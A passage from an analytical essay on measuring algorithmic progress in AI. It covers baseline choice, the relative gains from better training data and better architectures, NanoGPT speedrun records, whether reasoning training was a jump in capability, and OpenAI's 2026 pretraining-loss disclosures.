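When a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more and more compute. The developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

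Both calculations are correct. The comparison with an LSTM shows how much compute it would take to build today's models with 2012 methods, while the comparison with an ordinary transformer shows whether developers have since found anything better than that transformer.

Measuring a jump against an old baseline can exaggerate it. A new architecture might be 5,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of today's largest models, but if the transformer it replaces is already 2,500 times as efficient as an LSTM, the discovery only doubles efficiency. The best baseline is therefore the leading method just before the discovery, at the scale that leading developers use.

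### Better text or better models?

The removal tests did not measure the effect of the training text, which has improved a great deal. Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments to separate the effect of better text from that of better models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe for training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

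Better text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the whole period, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. The two hardly depended on each other, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The comparison starts after the invention of the transformer, so it leaves out the largest change in the earlier breakdown.

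The starting text was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select the pages most likely to improve a model. This selection may favour the newer text especially on benchmarks. The 12-fold gain is four times the threefold gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* allowed for better text, and that difference would fill more than half of the 6.5-fold gap in the paper's total.

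Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on models mattered little. In their view, its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can become too slow. An innovation that removes one of these obstacles may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, but a run at 10^26 FLOP might fail completely without it. Their experiment did not measure this benefit, because every model in it was small enough to train without such innovations.

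They also suspected that better text matters less for large models. A small model benefits from careful selection because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat it many times, which hurts performance. Forethought cites a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helped when compute was limited but became less helpful as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all. The gain from better text may therefore shrink with scale, unlike the gain from the transformer, which grows.

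The two experiments cover different model sizes and periods, so neither can replace the other. Most of the progress in small models trained since 2019 came from the training text, while most of the progress in large models over the longer period from 2012 probably came from one change of architecture. Patel and Han compared only one recipe and one collection of text per year, so their results are weak evidence on whether any single idea brought a large share of the gain.

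### Single steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which every improvement is a separate entry. It began with a program by Andrej Karpathy that trained the smallest version of GPT-2. Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a language model on web text until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. They may change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, but the model can use at most 124 million parameters per token, according to Gundlach.

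Because the hardware is fixed, the record time shows the combined effect of better algorithms and better programming. It fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to about three minutes by January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes almost no progress from then until July 2025, followed by a further fall of about 20% by autumn. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction overall.

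Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the records since January 2025. Apart from two adjustments to how the organisers measured time, the list contains 76 reductions:

| Reduction in training time | Number of records |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 31 |
| 1% to 1.9% | 23 |
| 2% to 4.9% | 17 |
| 5% to 9.9% | 3 |
| 40.9% | 1 |
| 83.2% | 1 |

The median record cut training time by 1.1%. A typical one came from rewriting a piece of code to run faster on the chip, changing the batch size or removing a layer. The 74 smaller records together made training about 3.3 times as fast. The two largest, both from 2026, made it another ten times as fast and account for two-thirds of the total speedup on a log scale.

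The first of these cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 by combining a new set of optimizer methods, lower-precision arithmetic, a network with fewer layers, a large table of short token sequences and several other changes. If the contestants had submitted these changes separately, the record might show several medium-sized steps instead. The size of a step in the list therefore depends partly on how contestants grouped their changes into entries.

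Brunborg's own entry then cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, and it comes much closer to being a single idea. The contest computers have ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as H100 chips, and the CPUs had been mostly idle until then. Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. It then has fewer common phrases to learn, and it can predict passages that it probably never saw in training. On several such passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2.

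This is a small example of a compute overhang, since a new method used processors that had been idle. The method also gave the model access to far more text. A frontier model has already trained on enormous amounts of text and can store much more of it, so the same method would probably help it less.

Between January 2025 and March 2026 the time fell about 2.5-fold, halving roughly every ten and a half months. At that pace, the record of 39.9 seconds equalled about eight months of progress, and the record of 6.7 seconds equalled a little over two years. Only Brunborg's record would count as a jump, and only within the contest.

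METR also classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by how original they were. Fairly simple changes made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31-fold. Methods taken directly from existing papers or software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of earlier work gave threefold, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. One entry sped up training by 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Much of the early progress therefore came from adopting what researchers elsewhere already knew.

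METR called only one record a breakthrough, the third, which introduced the optimizer Muon. An ordinary optimizer can make large changes to a layer in a few directions and very small ones in the rest. Muon evens these out before applying the update, so the layer also learns from the weaker directions. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Byrnes's critic said that Muon saves half the compute, which equals about eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. Muon was thus an important innovation by the standards of the field, but too small to be a jump by itself.

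The list of records also leaves out most of the effort. METR noted that it includes only the ideas that worked. In May 2026 three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record after dozens of failed experiments, as *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) recounts. In a related contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer, two AI agents used about 10,000 training runs to cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell from the list whether a large step came from an easy discovery or an unusual amount of work.

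The contest's small scale is a more serious limit. Because the number of parameters is capped, the contest can't reveal gains that grow with model size, the kind that dominated the history of language models. Gundlach pointed out that some contestants also exploit details of the contest. One record came from ruling out impossible continuations when scoring the model, which doesn't improve how the model learns. The contest is good evidence that most successful ideas are small and a few are much larger, but not of how large a step at the frontier might be.

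Larger experiments occasionally produce gains well above the contest's usual 1%. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) describes a method that made pretraining two to three times as fast for a model with 10 billion parameters. For the first 20% to 40% of training, the model reads and predicts groups of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones, then trains normally. At an eight-month halving time, the saving equals between eight and thirteen months of progress, so it is a borderline jump. However, the faster run used about two trillion tokens of text, compared with about one trillion for the ordinary run, so the method saves compute partly by using more data.

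## Was training models to reason a jump?

Reasoning training teaches a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent model trained this way, in September 2024. Mainly through this method, OpenAI moved more than a year ahead of the old trend within 11 months of releasing GPT-4o, its earlier flagship. That makes reasoning training a jump, though a fairly small one. Progress was also faster afterwards, partly because companies spent much more on the method.

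### Learning from checkable problems

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Writing 10,000 tokens of working before answering a hard question therefore lets it use thousands of times as much computation as answering at once in a few tokens, and each step can build on the earlier ones. But a model that has only learned to imitate text uses the extra tokens poorly. It repeats itself, loses track or builds on an early mistake.

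Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the room well. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
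3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version in which the size of the adjustment for attempt i depends on its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody grades the individual steps, but habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a failing approach, become more common, and the chains of reasoning tend to grow longer.

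If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from it because there is no right answer to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is 81%. Better pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning worthwhile even if the learning algorithm stays the same. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

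### From o1 to o3

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, and that o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each question.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of the method. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

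The table gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using data that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026.

| Model | Release | Reasoning training | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
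| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model and released them less than a month apart, so pretraining can't explain the 6.6-point difference between them. The extra training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to a rough estimate in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That is less than a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. The comparison may understate the method's effect, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier R1 model.

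Some individual tests showed far larger leaps. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, each with an unfamiliar rule to work out. The best GPT models had gone from 0% to 5% in four years, and then o3 scored 75.7%. François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation behind the test, called this a "step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, so the result is weaker evidence of a leap in general ability.

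### GPT-4o and o3 compared

The cleanest comparison at the frontier became possible in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different scores, something other than the loss must therefore explain the difference.

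GPT-4o and o3 are such a pair. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that their losses were roughly the same but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The similar losses would make sense if OpenAI had built both on the same pretrained model or on closely related ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it did, according to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, so outsiders have to guess from prices and from how recent each model's knowledge is.

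Before April 2024, the best ECI score rose by about 8.3 points a year. At that rate, the gain is worth:

(149 − 127) / 8.3 = 2.6 years of progress

The two scores appear to come from Anthropic's version of the index. On Epoch AI's version, the gap is 18.3 points, or 2.2 years. Some of this progress would have happened anyway in the 11 months between the releases. Subtracting that time, as AI Impacts did in its study of technological leaps, leaves 1.7 years on Anthropic's scores and 1.3 on Epoch AI's.

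The earlier rate is also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% interval running from 6 to 11 points a year. Across that range, the lead over the trend on Epoch AI's own scores could be from 2.1 years down to 0.7 years. The lowest figures would not count as a jump after this subtraction.

Comparing o3 with GPT-4.5, the best model of the same period without reasoning training, gives a similar answer and avoids the subtraction. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and had a lower pretraining loss, yet o3 came out only seven weeks after GPT-4.5 and scored 9.4 points higher than it, a lead of 1.1 years at the earlier rate. METR's measure of task length provides another check. GPT-4o could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 9 minutes, and o3 could complete half of those that take 91 minutes. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, this tenfold increase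 would take about 1.9 years.

These are all years of overall progress, not of algorithmic progress alone. They also depend on a point meaning the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. The essay also warns that the accelerations in ECI and METR's measure might share a measurement flaw, so METR's measure is not fully independent support for the acceleration in ECI.

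### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures to find out whether progress had sped up more generally: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task length, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score, t is time and the other letters are constants:

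| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to each kind of model | A new level and a new slope for reasoning models |
| Line with an optional break | Two joined straight lines, or one | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
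| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by the power p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit before a fixed date |

A curve with more constants can fit past data better without predicting future data any better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to data from the early models, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

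The reasoning split performed best across the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their trend was roughly two to three times as steep. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, with no break. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers. Epoch AI cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

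### A higher level or a steeper trend?

In Epoch AI's later analysis, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, while the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. If training models to reason had produced only a one-time gain, progress would have returned to its old rate afterward.

Comparing the fitted lines at different dates separates the two parts of the gain, a higher starting level and a steeper slope. In mid-September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their line was already about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. That equals roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate, slightly too little for a jump. By late February 2025 the gap was 8.3 points, or more than 16 months of progress. Together, the two parts made the gain large enough to count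 as a jump, and after the first few months the slope mattered more.

The other Epoch AI analysis seems to place the change too early. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the best scores and found that the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The best-fitting date for the break was April 2024, five months before o1-preview. However, because the two lines have to meet, they cannot show a sudden jump in scores, and if one occurs, the fit will tend to put the change of slope too early. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models meet around February 2024 when extended backwards, so an April break is compatible with a jump in September.

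But progress may have accelerated earlier. The best non-reasoning models gained only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then another 10 points by the release of GPT-4.5 less than a year later. Reasoning training therefore can't explain all of the acceleration in 2024, unless developers of non-reasoning models were already borrowing from it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements provide the reward, is a less likely cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* rejects this explanation. OpenAI had been using the method since at least January 2022, when it released InstructGPT.

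The strongest sign of a continuing gain comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's pretraining loss and estimated how ECI scores depended on that loss and on release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from outside pretraining.

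A single discovery in 2024 would not by itself produce this pattern, because every model in the sample already had reasoning training. Something kept improving afterwards, though part of that improvement may come from distilling stronger closed models rather than from better methods.

### How much came from spending more?

Companies also put much more effort into reinforcement learning. In *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI said it had increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning its models do when answering by another factor of ten, and that performance kept improving with more compute. A steeper trend could therefore reflect a rise in spending more than a lasting fall in recalcitrance.

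The first increases in spending were unusually cheap because reinforcement learning started from such a small share of the total. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units of compute:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much compute as pretraining. An xAI slide from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied about 100% for that model. On these rough numbers, a company could go from the first row to the second with almost no extra compute, but going from the third row to the fourth would require more than five times the total compute.

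This was a compute overhang of the kind Bostrom described. Developers already had the machines and the pretrained models, and a new method gave them a worthwhile way to use both. Once spending on reinforcement learning matches spending on pretraining, this source of rapid growth should weaken. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models had not slowed by June 2026. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had started to fall about seven times faster early that year. Better pretraining could therefore have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning.

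The amount of compute used per answer also matters. In the December 2024 test of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, using 172 times as much compute raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, a modest gain compared with the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%. The extra compute helped mainly because o3 had been trained to make use of it.

The early gain is therefore better evidence of a better method than the later slope is. R1 improved on V3 within weeks, at little extra cost. o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, and outsiders can't tell how much the method itself had improved, because the leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use for this stage.

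### Different companies, different dates

If one discovery had made AI easier to improve for everyone, progress at the leading companies should have sped up soon after they learned of it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, but at different times. Epoch AI's scores fit this fairly well. The table shows each company's average gain between successive models, in points per year.

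| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 2 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 11 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Mid-2024 to spring 2025 | 20 (GPT-4o to o3) | 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4) |
| Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 14 (o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro) | 19 (Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5) |

OpenAI's speedup coincided with reasoning training and was abrupt, partly because progress had been so slow the year before. GPT-4o was also faster and cheaper to use than GPT-4, but the index does not measure speed or price. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but its fastest period in the table came later. These rates depend on which models are compared, and the score for Claude 2 is uncertain by several points either way.

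The record of the world's best score combines these separate histories. Its break in 2024 mostly reflects OpenAI's move to reasoning models, and Anthropic's later acceleration helps keep the trend steep. This could also explain why smoothly accelerating curves fitted some of Epoch AI's data almost as well as a single break did. Anthropic's acceleration may have had other causes, including AI helping with its research, a possibility METR has examined. Because the two companies accelerated at different times, a sudden fall in recalcitrance across the field in 2024 seems less likely. The timing fits better with a method whose benefits depend on when each company develops and scales it.

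### Chain-of-thought prompting and other precursors

The main ideas behind reasoning training were public well before o1. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large language model solved more problems if its prompt included examples with the working written out. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the score of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% without further training. It helped small models little or not at all. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that simply telling a model to think step by step could also produce large gains.

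STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in March 2022, was an even closer precursor. The researchers had a model write out its reasoning for many questions, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. STaR thus already rewarded reasoning according to whether the answer was right. On a test of common sense, their 6-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a model 30 times its size trained to answer directly.

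These precursors fit Christiano's expectation that weaker working versions come before a major method. They also make the later gain over GPT-4o smaller than the full effect of reasoning. By 2024, ordinary models routinely wrote out their steps on mathematics problems, so GPT-4o's score already included much of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. Measuring from models that answered without writing out steps would show a larger gain, spread over about three years.

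Yudkowsky's view has some support too. STaR was public for two and a half years before o1, and it barely changed the trend in the best scores. Small improvements in the learning algorithm and better pretrained models may have mattered together, since reinforcement learning works poorly until a model sometimes gets hard problems right. Someone who had repeatedly tested the method on the newest models might have seen this point approaching, much as an observer could have predicted when aircraft would have the range to cross the Atlantic.

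Even at the frontier, the gain came in several steps. On Epoch AI's scores, o1-preview was 7 points above GPT-4o, o1 was another 7 points higher, and o3 was 4 points above that. Each step was less than a year of progress at the earlier rate. Only the three steps together, over 11 months, were large enough to count as a jump.

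## Do AI companies' training records show a sudden drop?

OpenAI's records show a sudden drop in pretraining loss. Loss had barely fallen for three years, then began to fall several times faster in early 2026. Over the next nine months, it fell as much as it would have in about five years at the earlier rate. It is much less clear that AI had become easier to improve. Either a better method or a larger training run could have lowered the loss, and OpenAI may have put two years of research into use at once. Broader measures of capability did not start rising faster at the same time, and Anthropic's loss showed a much smaller change in pace.

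### The break in OpenAI's losses

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It tested each model on the same text that it had kept out of training, taken from its own codebase. Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a program to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of text. He therefore wanted developers to adopt this loss as a shared measure of progress.

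OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, and Raschka explains how to calculate it. For each token in the text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then average the negative natural logarithms over all n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.693. The table shows some of OpenAI's loss values, as listed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

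| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

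At the faster rate, nine months bring a fall of 0.117. Dividing by the earlier rate gives the size in years:

0.117 / 0.022 = 5.3 years of progress

Subtracting the nine months themselves leaves OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its old trend. With METR's wider range, the lead is between two and seven years. This easily counts as a jump when measured by loss.

The earlier rate is a poor baseline, though. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. So after releasing GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI did not release another model that predicted text as well until spring 2026. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The flat trend may partly reflect which models OpenAI chose to build and sell, rather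 than how hard it was to lower the loss.

### Why loss cannot separate methods from compute

A simplified scaling law makes the problem clear. Let C be training compute and G the accumulated compute-equivalent gain from better methods, so that G × C is effective compute. Then:

L = E + k(G × C)^(−γ)

E is again the loss that no model can remove, and k and γ are constants. The loss depends on G and C only through their product. If effective compute rises 30-fold, the developer may have used 30 times the compute with the old methods, improved the methods 30-fold with the same compute, or combined ten times the compute with a threefold improvement in methods. The loss is the same in all three cases, but in the first, AI has not become easier to improve.

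OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Models trained with the same methods would then lie along one curve, and later models trained with a better method would fall below it. A company could get a clearer answer by training models of several sizes with both its old and new methods, as researchers did with LSTMs and transformers.

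In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) called on AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress, and guessed that they already measure it every few months. Measuring that often keeps the baseline for each comparison recent.

### Could the break be an artefact?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph came from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI had admitted to having only a small amount of held-out text.

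GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may distort the comparison because log-perplexity is an average per token. If a new tokenizer covers the same text with 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by about 11%, for example from 0.81 to 0.90, even though the model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the pace changed less than sevenfold in 2026. But the change of tokenizer in 2024 cannot explain why the loss fell in 2026.

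Details of training can also change the loss. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, listed ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. If any of these affected OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025, the later fall looks larger than it was.

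A single change in procedure should produce a single step in the loss, but OpenAI's loss fell over several models, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. Such an artefact therefore probably explains only part of the break.

Changes in training text could have a more gradual effect. All the test text is OpenAI's own code, so a model would predict it better after training on more code, or on code in a similar style, without improving as much at anything else. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss for this reason. Raschka mentioned the share of code in the training mix as an example of an unglamorous choice that still brings gains.

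New training text can lower a model's loss on a test because the model learns more from each token or merely because the text resembles the test. Only the first is a real improvement in method, and in Patel and Han's small models it brought more progress than changes to the models themselves. Publishing losses on other material, such as novels, medical papers and code from unrelated companies, would show which of the two OpenAI had found.

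### Two years of research in one model

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed an explanation that requires no breakthrough. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and used its idle capacity in a few progressively larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is very close to the break in METR's fit.

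A rough calculation suggests that this could be enough. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. If the company's computing power grew that fast while its training runs stayed the same size for two years, it could then make them nine times larger. Ho and colleagues measured a 2.8-fold gain each year from better methods, which would multiply effective compute by about eight over the same two years. Together, these would raise effective compute about 70-fold within months, even though neither research nor spending had sped up.

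Both inputs are uncertain. The spending figure includes the cost of running models for customers, so the computing power available for training may have grown faster or more slowly than spending. The example still shows why rising budgets alone are a weak explanation. If a budget triples every year, the loss follows a steady trend, and it bends only if the company holds back its training runs and then catches up.

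The dates fit a series of larger training runs fairly well. gw inferred from hints in OpenAI's chart that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which would leave time for at least one larger run in between. Most of the fall in loss also came after GPT-5.5, which fits a series of larger runs better than a single release that contained the whole backlog.

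gw did not claim to have proved this, but called it the null hypothesis to beat and criticised METR for leaving it out. It makes a prediction that later data can test. A backlog is a one-time gain, so once OpenAI has used it up, the loss should go back to falling slowly. The unreleased model from November was another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, or 1.3 years of progress at the old rate, so the fast period had not obviously ended. If the loss is still falling at the same pace late in 2027, a backlog from before 2026 will be a poor explanation.

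### A breakthrough, or help from AI?

If OpenAI discovered a new training method around the end of 2025, that would be the closest match to Bostrom's sudden fall in recalcitrance. The losses are compatible with such a discovery, but they are equally compatible with the company adopting dozens of ordinary improvements together, each as hard to find as before.

AI assistance could have led to better methods, so the two aren't competing explanations. In Bostrom's terms, it would add optimization power, and recalcitrance might not have changed. But AI assistance doesn't fit well with a break in February. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, expected a delay between the release of a useful model and its effect on AI progress, because training takes time and researchers need to learn how to use the model. dprkay guessed that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to appear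 than those to post-training. To cause the break, AI would therefore have had to make OpenAI's pretraining research much faster by some time in 2025.

Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This forecast is weak evidence of what happened in early 2026. AI assistance is a more plausible cause of the later part of the fall than of the earlier part, because OpenAI had stronger models by then.

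### Why capability scores did not break

If pretraining had suddenly become several times more productive, OpenAI's models should have improved faster at everything else too. They did not, at least by the usual measures. According to Techkoll, METR found that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor its own METR Capability Index (MCI) showed a break in early 2026. METR had used the MCI in its November 2026 assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

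OpenAI's scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI show how loosely the two kinds of measurement are connected:

| Period | Change in log-perplexity | Gain in ECI | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3, 11 months | −0.002 | 22 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, 19 months | −0.141 | 27 | 17 |

The loss fell about 70 times as much in the longer period, but the index rose more slowly. Most of the gain up to o3 came from reasoning training, whose effect the loss doesn't measure.

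On December 5, 2026, three METR researchers offered an explanation. A model's score depends on how well it predicts each token and how well it uses many tokens in a row, for example to work through a problem before answering. Neither index limits how much a model can write. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of tokens before 2026 and mainly from better prediction afterwards, the loss trend would change abruptly while the scores kept rising steadily. The table gives a made-up example.

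| | Points a year from better prediction | Points a year from better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

For this to work, one source of progress has to weaken at about the time the other strengthens. That could happen by coincidence, or because a company moved staff and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. METR said the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports and does not necessarily represent the view of the whole organisation.

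One could test this explanation by scoring the same models when they have to answer without writing out any reasoning. If the explanation is right, those scores should break from their earlier trend in early 2026. There is some support for it from OpenAI, which has found that its models can do more tasks without a written chain of reasoning as loss falls, according to 机器之心.

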